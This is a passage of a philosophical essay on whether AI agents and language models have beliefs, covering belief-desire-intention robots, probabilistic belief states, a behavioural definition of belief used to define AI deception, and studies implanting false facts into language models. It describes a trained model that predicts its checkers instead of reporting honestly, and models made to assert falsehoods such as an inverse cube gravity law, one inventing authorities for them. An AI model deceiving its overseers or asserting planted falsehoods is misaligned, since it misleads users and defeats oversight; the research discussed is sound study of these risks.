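Dennett and Davidson both accept that two interpretations can sometimes fit equally well. Suppose that a man takes his umbrella because his credence in rain, multiplied by how much he minds getting wet, comes to 1 unit, which just outweighs the nuisance of carrying it. He might have a credence of 0.5 and mind getting wet by 2 units, or a credence of 0.1 and mind it by 10. We can't tell which from his taking the umbrella, but we could find out more by seeing how he bets on the weather. If two interpretations still fitted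 equally well after we had considered everything he did or was disposed to do, Dennett and Davidson would say that there was no fact about which one was correct, whereas Fodor would look inside the man's head for the answer.

### Does pretence have the same role?

The best-known objection to defining belief by its effects is Velleman's argument from the child who pretends to be an elephant and imagines that a chair is a pail of water. But as O'Brien quotes him, Velleman is attacking only the view that a disposition like the one in Stalnaker's formula is enough to make an attitude a belief. That view covers only outputs. A definition that also included inputs and internal relations could distinguish imagining from belief even if their outputs were exactly the same. The child needs no evidence that the chair is a pail to imagine it, and she doesn't stop when she looks at the chair. The woman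 on the platform needed the departure board to believe that the train is late, and she will stop believing it when she sees the train arrive on time.

Ichino takes this view. She agrees with Velleman that imaginings and beliefs motivate people in the same ways, but holds that they differ in what causes them and in the inferences that connect them with other attitudes. A functionalist can therefore accept everything Velleman says about the child's behaviour.

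Many functionalists would accept much less. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* argues that Velleman's argument relies on two senses of "motivational role". It is implausible that belief and imagination have the same role in the stronger sense, and the claim that they do in the weaker sense doesn't help to explain anything. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) finds that a related problem affects all recent attempts to show that imagination motivates action. In each case, the imagining may move people only through other beliefs, such as the child's beliefs about how elephants behave.

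Another reply is that belief and pretence affect behaviour in different ranges of situations. If the child becomes thirsty during the game, she will go to the kitchen, not the chair. A child who believed that the chair was a pail of water would look there first, or at least consider it. To tell belief from pretence, we should see what someone does when her purposes change, rather than watch her for longer while they stay the same. We would expect this from Van Leeuwen's claim that beliefs determine when people act on what they imagine, since the child goes to the kitchen because she believes that the chair is dry.

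A spy who has lived abroad for twenty years under a false identity is a harder case. In daily life he behaves as if he had been born in Ghent. But he would answer if his old employers telephoned, and he would not be surprised to find no record of his birth in the city archives. These dispositions count against his believing that he was born there, even if nobody ever calls and he never visits the archives. If he lost them and began to seem to remember a childhood in Ghent, it would be more natural to say that he had come to believe his own story than that he was still pretending.

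The reply from evidence also faces a problem, because some attitudes that look like beliefs hardly respond to evidence. A man with a delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, whatever evidence he sees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three accounts of such attitudes, which include delusions and some religious and political convictions. Lisa Bortolotti concludes from delusions that belief doesn't have to respond to evidence. Van Leeuwen puts religious and political convictions in a different category from ordinary beliefs. Others, including Carolina Flores and Grace Helton, think that people with these attitudes can still respond to evidence, but that something else, such as a need to protect their self-image, keeps them from doing so. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when dropped.

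The comparison with the glass could be used to defend any claim about what someone believes. We know the glass is fragile because we can take it out of the foam. We would likewise need some reason to think the man would listen to evidence if he had less to lose by doing so.

### Is the aim of truth already part of the role?

If responding to evidence is part of what distinguishes belief from pretence, Velleman might say that the causal-role account includes the aim of truth under another name. This point has some merit, because the descriptive half of Shah and Velleman's account, that belief is regulated for truth, is a claim about what causes beliefs to form, grow stronger and disappear. A functionalist can accept that claim unchanged as a description of belief's inputs.

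The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functionalists cannot always be clearly distinguished from philosophers who say that belief has the biological function of being true. It suggests that these philosophers define belief by its inputs alone, whereas functionalists who deny that belief has a special aim of truth define it at least partly by its outputs.

Even if both accounts include evidence, they still differ, because a state's biological function depends on its history, while its causal role depends on what it would do now. Two states could have the same role but different histories. The causal-role account therefore counts the people in Rosen's 15-year-old world as believers, which the biological version cannot do. We could include a species' history in what "typically" causes a belief, but then the causal-role account would no longer count these people as believers, and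 it seems right to count them.

The word "typically" also seems to bring truth into the causal role. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, looking at a red shirt typically causes the belief that it is red *in conditions favourable to accurate perception*. We could remove the mention of accuracy by listing the conditions instead, such as daylight, open eyes and a short distance. But we would list daylight rather than candlelight because people judge colours more accurately in daylight.

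A causal role based on psychological findings might contain much less regulation for truth. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that people who are strongly committed to a cult can believe in it even more firmly after seeing undeniable evidence of its failings. They also report a "sleeper effect", in which a claim that people rejected because of its source gains strength as they stop connecting it with that source. If laws like these define belief, then the mechanisms that regulate it protect people's good opinion of themselves as well as tracking the truth, and it would be misleading to say that the role contains only the aim of truth.

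Truth matters in a different way on the output side because, on Stalnaker's account, a belief produces actions that would tend to satisfy the person's desires if the belief were true. If the woman goes for a coffee because she wrongly believes that the 8:15 is late, she will miss it. A functionalist can therefore explain why false beliefs are usually bad for the people who have them without saying that beliefs aim at anything.

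But this does not give every belief a standard of correctness. If the 8:15 breaks down in a tunnel, the woman will be glad she missed it, but her belief that it was late was still mistaken. Other beliefs never affect what anyone does. An American may believe that a church in Nice has a green door when the door is blue, though he will never go there and nobody will ever ask him about it. A causal-role theorist can say that his belief is false, but she needs something besides its causal role to say that he ought not to hold it.

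## Writing the causal role into an agent

An engineer who accepts the causal-role account can build a component that plays the role of belief, so she doesn't have to search the machine for beliefs. She can also ignore the machine's internal workings and define its beliefs by the choices it makes.

A delivery robot can illustrate both methods. It has to reach a laboratory, and the short route passes through a door that may be locked. This route takes 2 minutes if the door is open and 10 if it is locked, because the robot then has to turn back. A detour always takes 5 minutes. The robot sets out with a credence of 0.2 that the door is locked. It has a sensor that sometimes misreports whether the door is locked.

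### A store of beliefs

Belief-desire-intention architectures give an agent separate components for beliefs, desires and intentions. They draw on the philosophy of Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why an agent needs each component, using an air-traffic system that was then on trial at Sydney airport. The system receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some times, so no single reading covers the wind everywhere. It therefore needs a component that stores information about its surroundings and is updated after each new reading. Rao and Georgeff define this component by its causal role, calling it the system's beliefs whether it is a variable, a database or a set of logical formulas.

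*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives a formal model of how such a store guides action. The robot has a set of beliefs B, some goals and a library of plans. Each plan π has a trigger and a condition γ(π). When the trigger occurs, the robot adopts the plan as its intention if

B ⊨ γ(π),

which means that the robot's beliefs logically entail the condition. An order from the laboratory might trigger two of the delivery robot's plans, a detour with the condition "the door is locked" and the short route with the condition "the door is open". If B contains "the door is locked", the robot takes the detour. The same sentence in a file of practice questions would have no effect on its route. The engineer who found two formulas for water in a robot's memory could likewise check which of them the robot's plans rely on.

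The component's name doesn't determine whether it contains beliefs. If a programmer renamed the store "wishes", the robot would take the same routes, and a file called "beliefs" would contain no beliefs if no plan used it. Rao and Georgeff accept that a system can meet a specification in terms of beliefs without having a separate data structure for them. They recommend a separate structure because it makes the system easier to build, check and maintain, and helps it communicate with people.

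In their logical theory of belief, an agent's beliefs are consistent, and the agent believes everything that follows from them. No program could work out all these consequences, so the store they built holds only simple facts about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if". The delivery robot could store "the door is locked", but not "either the door is locked or the sensor is broken".

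The store also has no degrees of belief. If a robot stores "the door is locked" whenever its unreliable sensor reports this, it treats a doubtful report as a fact. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveyed 98 papers that combine machine learning with agents of roughly this kind. It found that turning uncertain outputs into reliable beliefs is still a problem, partly because neural networks can be overconfident. In the standard design, a belief revision function compares new information with existing beliefs and resolves any conflict. Only 7 of the papers used machine learning for this step, and most of those updated beliefs without dealing with conflicts.

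Half of the papers used language models in their agents. Some of these agents keep their beliefs as text, which a person can read and correct. In others, the beliefs are only implicit in the language model's weights, so an investigator has no separate store to inspect and must again search the machine for beliefs.

### A belief state with probabilities

The robot doesn't have to turn the sensor's report into a yes or a no, because it can store a probability instead. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot that finds its way around an office building although its movements and its sensors are both unreliable. One part of the robot, the state estimator, maintains a "belief state", which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. Another part, the policy, chooses an action on the basis of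 the belief state. After the robot takes action a and makes observation o, the estimator replaces the old belief state b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a changes the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o in state s′ after that action. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula is Bayes's rule, adjusted for what the robot's action may have changed.

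Reading the sensor doesn't change the lock, so the delivery robot can leave T out. Suppose the sensor reports "locked" with probability 0.9 if the door is locked and 0.3 if it is open. After a report of "locked", the robot's credence that the door is locked becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

If its credence is c, the short route takes

2(1 − c) + 10c = 2 + 8c

minutes on average. This is more than the 5 minutes of the detour when c is greater than 0.375. Before the report, the robot would have gone to the door, since the short route would have taken 3.6 minutes on average. After the report, this average rises to 5.43 minutes, so the robot takes the detour.

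With a 0.43 probability of being locked, the door is still more likely to be open, so a robot that stored only the most probable state of the world would store "open" and go to the door. Kaelbling and colleagues reject this kind of belief state because an agent needs to take its own uncertainty into account, for example to decide whether to gather more information. If the sensor's errors are independent, a second reading would reduce the delivery robot's average journey from 5 minutes to about 4, excluding the time for the reading. The reading is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 59 seconds, but a robot that had stored only "open" couldn't calculate this.

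Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that, if an agent has computed its belief state properly, it could learn nothing more about the current state of the world from further facts about its past. Everything it has learned about the world can therefore affect its actions through the belief state. This gives belief an unusually precise role, at least in an agent with a correct model of how its world works.

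Roboticists often call probabilities beliefs. In an exercise from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robot's "belief" that a door is open is 0.75. Philosophers would call this a credence. The belief state determines what the robot should do, but it doesn't settle whether a credence of 0.43 or 0.75 counts as believing something.

### Defining belief by choices

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that answers this question from an agent's choices alone. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent believes a proposition p if:

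1. it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false.

The definition refers only to behaviour, so an investigator can apply it without looking inside the agent or knowing any of its beliefs in advance. But she needs to know what the agent would have done if it had observed something else.

After the sensor's report, the delivery robot takes the detour, as it would if it had observed that the door was locked. If it had observed that the door was open, it would have taken the short route. The robot therefore believes the door is locked, even though its credence that the door is open is 0.57. By the same test, a rabbit that runs from a shadow with a 2% chance of being a hawk believes there is a hawk.

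Changing the length of the detour produces stranger results. Suppose the detour takes 1 minute, and further reports have raised the robot's credence that the door is locked to 0.99. The robot takes the detour, but it would have done so even after observing that the door was open. It fails the second condition, so it has no belief about the door. If the detour takes 9.5 minutes and the robot's credence that the door is locked is 0.9, it goes to the door, because the short route takes 9.2 minutes on average. According to the definition, it then believes that the door is *open*.

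Something similar happens in a game that Sahbane and colleagues use to illustrate the definition. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It observes which it is, then defends or retreats. Its opponent sees only this choice, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. In the equilibrium they describe, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. When the signaller is weak, the opponent doesn't attack, but would have if it had observed the weakness. The opponent therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, which is the result the definition should give. But the signaller defends whether it is weak or strong, so it does not count as believing that it is weak, although it has just observed this.

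In the air-traffic system, the scheduling agent keeps to a landing sequence as long as it believes that the next aircraft can still arrive on time. New wind readings may change the system's information without changing the sequence. Keeping the sequence is a sensible way to save computation, but a test based only on the scheduler's choices would not detect what it had learned about the wind.

### What Ward and colleagues could reply

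Ward and colleagues could point out that they wanted to define deception. On their definition, an agent deceives another about p if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes p, and the agent does not itself believe p. The weak signaller meets these conditions, since it does not believe it is strong. Beliefs that don't affect anyone's choice may not matter for this purpose. This reasonably defends the definition as part of a theory of deception, but it doesn't show that the weak signaller has no belief about its own strength.

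They could also say that the delivery robot has too few options. Suppose it can take one more sensor reading, which takes half a minute. With a 5-minute detour, the reading is worthwhile whenever the robot's credence that the door is locked is between about 0.26 and 0.62. At 0.43, the robot will take the reading, which it would not do if it had already observed whether the door was locked. It therefore no longer counts as believing either that the door is locked or that it is open, which seems right for an agent this unsure. An agent that can check things before it acts will often behave differently from one that already knows the answer, so the definition should work better in realistic settings than in very simple ones.

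Extra readings don't help when the detour takes 1 minute, because the door doesn't matter to the robot's decision. Ward and colleagues could then consider what the robot would do if the detour were longer. With a credence of 0.99, it would take any detour shorter than 9.92 minutes, but with a credence of 0.43, only those shorter than 5.43 minutes. Its choices over a range of detours would reveal its credence, just as Ramsey could infer a walker's credence from how far she would go to ask the way.

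But they would have to say which of these choices determine what the robot believes. With a credence of 0.43, it would act as though the door were locked if the detour took 5 minutes, and as though it were open if the detour took 6. We could require it to act as though the door were locked for every detour between 2 and 9 minutes, in which case it would need a credence above 0.875. If we included every detour shorter than 10 minutes, it would have to be certain. Choosing the range of situations therefore sets the credence threshold for belief.

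They might instead accept that belief is relative to a decision, so that the robot believes the door is locked when it is choosing between the door and a 5-minute detour. But we usually attribute beliefs to explain choices. If believing that the door is locked is just choosing the detour under these conditions, the belief does little to explain the choice. The robot's credence of 0.43 and the travel times explain it much better, and they also predict what the robot will do if the detour gets longer.

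### Beliefs as a causal model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects and probabilities specify how each variable depends on its causes. The diagrams also include the agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. One diagram describes how the environment works, and another describes how the agent takes it to work. The agent's credence in a proposition is the probability that its own diagram assigns to the proposition, conditional on what the agent has observed.

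The delivery robot's diagram has one arrow from the lock to the sensor's report and another from the lock to the journey time. The arrows determine how the robot's credences should change when the environment does. For example, if the robot learns that the sensor is stuck on "locked", it should remove the arrow from the lock to the report. The report is then no longer evidence about the door, so the robot's credence should go back to 0.2.

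Friedl and colleagues give the example of a suspicious football referee. His linesmen are always right, but he thinks they have taken bribes, so his diagram has no arrow from what happens on the pitch to what they report. When they correctly report that a player is onside, he ignores them and makes the honest mistake of ruling the player offside. A list of his credences would include his opinion that the player was offside, but the diagram also shows why the linesmen's report didn't change his mind.

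It is less clear what makes a particular diagram the agent's own. Friedl and colleagues use a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose nearly the best policy however their environment changes. As an agent gets closer to this ideal, its model of the environment must get closer to the true one. The theorem applies only when the best policy depends on the state of the environment. With a 1-minute detour, the best policy is the same whether or not the door is locked, so we couldn't infer from the robot's success what it thought about the door. The theorem is also least helpful for agents like the referee, whose models are badly wrong. For such agents, Friedl and colleagues assume a subjective model without specifying how to find it.

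They also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the true one and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. A robot that classified doors only as "passable" or "impassable" would violate the first assumption if the true model distinguished a locked door from one with a trolley in front of it. It would then be unclear what counted as an honest answer if someone asked the robot whether the door was locked.

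When the agent's model does contain the relevant variable, Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable. An honest delivery robot with a credence of 0.43 that the door is locked would therefore answer "open" and then take the detour. Yet by the 2023 definition, it would believe that the door was locked. Ward and Everitt worked on both papers, but the two definitions don't contradict each other, because the later one concerns the agent's best guess, which the agent may not believe. If the robot has to say which of 50 rooms contains a parcel, its honest answer might have a credence of only 0.03. Friedl and colleagues note that someone who asks the robot about the door might want to know its credence instead of its best guess, or whether it actually believes any answer.

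Because the agent's model is separate from its answers, Friedl and colleagues can prove a limit on what training can guarantee. Suppose people check the robot's answers about doors during training and never make a mistake. A capable enough robot could get a perfect score either by reporting its own best guess or by predicting what the checkers will say. The two strategies would give different answers only later, at a door that the checkers misjudge. If the training method doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another, it may produce a robot that uses either strategy. The theorem concerns training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and it doesn't show that a dishonest robot, which predicts the checkers, is likely.

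### How little is enough?

A thermostat set to 70 degrees turns on the heating when its reading falls below 70. It seems to meet both conditions in Ward and colleagues' definition for believing that the room is cold, because it acts as though it had observed this and would have acted differently if it had observed that the room was warm. It could also believe this falsely if someone held an ice pack against it.

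Sahbane and colleagues can avoid this result because they apply the definition only to agents, meaning systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone connected the thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep turning the cooler on in a cold room. It is therefore not an agent in this sense and has no beliefs, although it would meet the definition of belief if that definition were not restricted to agents.

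Rao and Georgeff's argument suggests a different reason to exclude the thermostat. The air-traffic system needs a store of beliefs because no single reading contains all the information it needs. The thermostat needs only its current reading, so it doesn't have to store earlier information and combine it with the new.

Chalmers would say that the thermostat has generalised propositional attitudes. These resemble beliefs and desires but don't require a mind, and their contents don't have to be structured like sentences. For example, a mouse's map-like representation of places can count as one. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to our ordinary notion of belief, so a dispute about which is *really* belief would be partly verbal.

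But so many systems have generalised attitudes that we learn little about a system by knowing it has them. Chalmers attributes attitudes to AI systems partly because people may find it very hard to follow an explanation that mentions only the algorithm. This reason doesn't apply to a thermostat, since anyone can understand a switch that closes below 70 degrees. The thermostat also has only one goal and, like the shop awning, draws no inferences.

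A very simple delivery robot could work in the same way. After one sensor reading, the original robot's credence that the door is locked is 0.43 if the sensor reports "locked" and 0.03 otherwise. A robot with no credences could make the same choices by following the rule "take the detour if the sensor reports 'locked', and otherwise use the door". The two robots would behave differently only if their circumstances changed. If building work lengthened the detour to 6 minutes, the original robot would use the door after a report of "locked", while the simple one would keep taking the detour until someone rewrote its rule. If the sensor reported "locked" twice, the original robot's credence would rise to 0.69, which it could use to decide both which way to go and whether to call a locksmith. An engineer could add these abilities to the simple robot one at a time, and there may be no exact point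 at which it would start to believe that the door was locked.

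## Testing language models for the causal role of belief

The engineer who built the delivery robot knows where it stores its credence about the door, because she wrote the program. Nobody writes a store of beliefs into a language model, so to find out whether a model has states with the causal role of belief, researchers have to infer this from its answers, or change something in the model and observe the effects.

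### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder start from an interpretationist definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. It says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder base an experiment on this definition without endorsing it. If a model has a degree of belief about some question, an observer should be able to infer that degree from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

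They used three tasks, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two conditions in a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

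For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how probable something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 posed four choices in three different ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. A second offered a bet that gained 9 points if he had the disease and lost 1 point if he didn't. In a third, failing to screen a sick patient cost 9 times as much as screening a healthy one. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when

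9p − (1 − p) > 0,

that is, when p is greater than 0.1. The costs in the third prompt favour screening at the same point.

The prompts state what is at stake and vary it while the evidence stays the same. This is a practical answer to Chisholm's objection that we can't infer a person's beliefs from their behaviour without knowing their desires.

Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief about a case by a hidden number z between 0 and 1. Their equation for a yes-or-no decision j is

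logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and βⱼ > 0.

αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model responds to prompt j and are the same for every case, while z is the same for every prompt about one case. Suppose α is 4 and β is 2 for the plain screening question. If z is 0.3 for a patient, the model recommends screening with probability 0.91, and if z is 0.05, with probability 0.13. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is about 0.12. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the model's answers vary around z itself.

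Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, any set of answers would pass the test, since a single number with enough digits could encode all 16, and nobody would call that number a degree of belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the α's and β's from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. They tested nine models. For the most capable ones, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). The scores were much lower for weaker models. Describing each case with two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

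Smolin and Wilder also tested the equation on choices they had left out when fitting it, either all those posed in one way or all those on one subject. For the best models, its predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in those choices. The probability these models gave when asked for one predicted their choices over 90% as well as all their other answers together.

Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack degrees of belief. A model may use the same z for every answer but turn it into choices inconsistently. Similarly, a doctor who dislikes gambling might refuse to bet on a diagnosis that she would readily act on.

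A hospital's risk calculator could pass this test perfectly by turning a patient's age and medical history into a probability, then applying the rule for each decision. According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), interpretationists like Dennett attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. That excludes the calculator, because its formula explains everything it does. It is much less clear that anyone has a better explanation than belief for why a language model's answers about kidneys, werewolves and experiments all fit the same equation.

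The sceptic whom Smolin and Wilder acknowledge might, for example, think that belief requires a certain kind of inner representation, and their experiment doesn't look inside the model. It also covers only single decisions. The cases contain different evidence, so z depends on evidence to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show whether z would change appropriately if the model learned something new about the same patient.

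### Making a model treat a falsehood as true

Most of what a language model has learned about settled matters is true, which makes it hard to distinguish what the model believes from what is the case. Researchers can get round this by implanting a falsehood and checking whether it acquires the role that the model's other information has. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts of four kinds, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B:

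- Egregious falsehoods contradict basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Subtle falsehoods are technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Some falsehoods concern events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. One is that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
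- Others concern events after the cutoff, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.

They compared three methods. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, a technique that alters the weights associated with particular facts. The third was further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which described a world where the fact was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions.

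To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks where the implanted fact mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another language model then judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both usually led the model to use the false fact in these tasks, though less so when it was egregiously false, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

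In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the implanted fact over four turns of conversation. Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Asking a trained model to think for longer did not consistently weaken the implanted fact, though these tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens, after which the model began to repeat itself.

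Models' acceptance of egregious falsehoods broke down more easily. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model has stored both laws and that different tasks activate different ones. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model is somewhere between believing and not believing the false law. Such cases may be more common than the experiments suggest, because Slocum and colleagues discarded replies that the judge found ambiguous.

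It is also unclear whether resisting a challenge is always a sign of belief. The opponent in these debates was right, and a person who kept insisting that cakes bake at 450°F after hearing good objections would have a firm belief that responded poorly to evidence. Slocum and colleagues have a slightly different aim, which is to measure whether an implanted fact behaves like the model's genuine knowledge, which should also survive an argument. Their results therefore measure how similar the two are. If the model didn't believe the ordinary facts to begin with, this similarity doesn't show that it believes the implanted one.

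#### Do the activations agree?

Slocum and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the model's activations to classify general-knowledge statements as true or false, then applied them to the implanted falsehoods and the true facts they replaced. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods.

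This is a problem for using such a probe to detect belief. The prompted model often abandoned the fact when challenged, as we would expect if it was only following the prompt, but the probe gave much the same reading for it as for the model that kept asserting the fact. A model may represent a proposition as true for the purposes of a conversation without relying on it as a believer would.

Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 ordinary facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on statements about 59 of these facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe could therefore learn any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths that carried over to a new fact. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods. With document training,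 however, it missed all the falsehoods about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe that can distinguish the falsehoods doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and they suspect that the probe exploited this. People can often tell recently learned facts from familiar ones while believing both. The most plausible falsehoods passed the strictest test, but they were also the easiest to implant. They concerned events after the model's cutoff, so the documents had no existing information to override, and the model already found many of them plausible.

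### Facts that a prompt switches on

Training a separate model for every false fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model, mainly a version of Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact they put inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training example had a true or false fact in the tag, followed by a document that took the fact for granted. After training, they gave the model new falsehoods, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They might then ask for a travel itinerary that took the capital's climate and altitude into account.

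The paper's "belief rate" is the proportion of replies in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with a tagged fact too, but it nearly always made clear where the fact came from.

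The original model qualified its conclusions by writing that they followed from the facts provided, much as the clerk attaches an "if" to the conclusions he draws from his supposition. The training removed this qualification. In one reply, the trained model also invented authorities to support the tagged fact and dismissed the real one as outdated. Someone who merely supposes that a train is late has no reason to do either.

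But a model can learn to leave out the "if" without changing its attitude, just as an actor can learn not to refer to the script. This worry applies especially to a version of the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained further with reinforcement learning. The reward required the model to act as if the fact were true and penalised any mention of the tag. They acknowledge that this training might change only what the model mentions, not how much it believes the fact.

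They therefore also examined the model's activations with a "Jacobian lens", a method that translates activations from the middle layers into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up much more than usual. In the trained model, they came up no more than for a true fact. This is good evidence that the trained model doesn't internally mark the fact as false. It doesn't rule out supposition, though, because the clerk can suppose that the train is late without regarding this as false. To detect supposition, researchers would need a sign that the model is treating the fact as provisional.

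A model's behaviour under challenge gives some indication of whether it believes its answer. Sutradhar and Roger twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The trained model kept to the tagged fact more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained on documents about that one fact. Its attitude was also weaker when the fact was egregious or concerned events after the cutoff. A clerk can suppose an absurdity as easily as a likely event, so the weaker attitude to egregious facts suggests that the model's other information has some influence on it, as it would on a belief.

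The model's state also depends on the tag. Sutradhar and Roger chose a rate of training at which the model went back to its usual answers when they removed the tag. At higher rates, it began to assert the falsehoods without the tag. The dependence on the tag makes the state look like a supposition, which someone can take up or drop on request. The woman on the platform's belief about the 8:15 also depends on a short text, the departure board, but she treats the board as evidence. She would stop trusting it if it listed the train as arriving from the Himalayas.

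Within one conversation, the state therefore seems to play most of belief's role in reasoning and action, but it is doubtful whether it is caused in the way a belief is. A better test would include information in the prompt about whether the tag was reliable. If the model relied on the tagged fact only when it had reason to trust the tag, that would be evidence that the state is a belief. When Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact, they mean only that it behaves as if it does, and they do not claim that it believes facts about its own situation.

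### Can a model change its mind?

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, which might seem to rule out belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) base an argument for this conclusion on Grace Helton's work. Helton holds that anyone who believes something is obliged to change her mind if she gets strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what she can't do. Believers must therefore be able to revise their beliefs. On this argument, a model that can't learn anything after training has no beliefs.

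Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn during a conversation. Their main example is few-shot learning, in which the prompt includes some sample answers. A model often does better on a question about Marie Curie's nationality if the user first gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi. They also cite a study by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner working out the hidden pattern behind a series of examples. GPT-2 learned quickly and improved with more examples, much as the ideal reasoner would.

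These examples show that a model can adapt, but it is less clear that it is revising a belief. The answers about Einstein and Gandhi show what kind of answer the user wants, and they don't contradict anything the model had previously treated as true. Corrections are a better test. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models abandoned false facts when challenged, but we can't tell from this alone whether they were responding to reasons or deferring to whoever was arguing with them. Researchers could challenge a model with good evidence in some cases and mere insistence in others, and see whether it yields only to the evidence.

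Forgetting the correction afterwards seems less important. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too. A man whose memory stopped recording new events ten years ago might believe every morning that an old friend lives in Leeds. His wife tells him that the friend has moved, and he accepts this and talks about it sensibly all day, but by the next morning he has forgotten. It would be strange to deny that he holds this belief each morning.

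Goldstein and Levinstein also consider a compromise in which the activations could be active beliefs, because they change during a conversation. The weights would hold stored representations that guide what the model does, but these would not be beliefs, because evidence doesn't change them. The man's stored information about Leeds is just as resistant to correction, and many of us would still call it a belief. Helton could reply that the man can revise it, if only for a day. But a model that can override its stored information for one conversation seems able to revise it in the same way.

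The weights can also change when developers train the model further. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents resemble testimony, and the implausible ones had a less lasting effect. However, the model can't choose whether to learn from a document. The training program adjusts the model's weights to predict whatever text the developers supply, whether it is a textbook or a fairy tale.

### Agents that keep a memory

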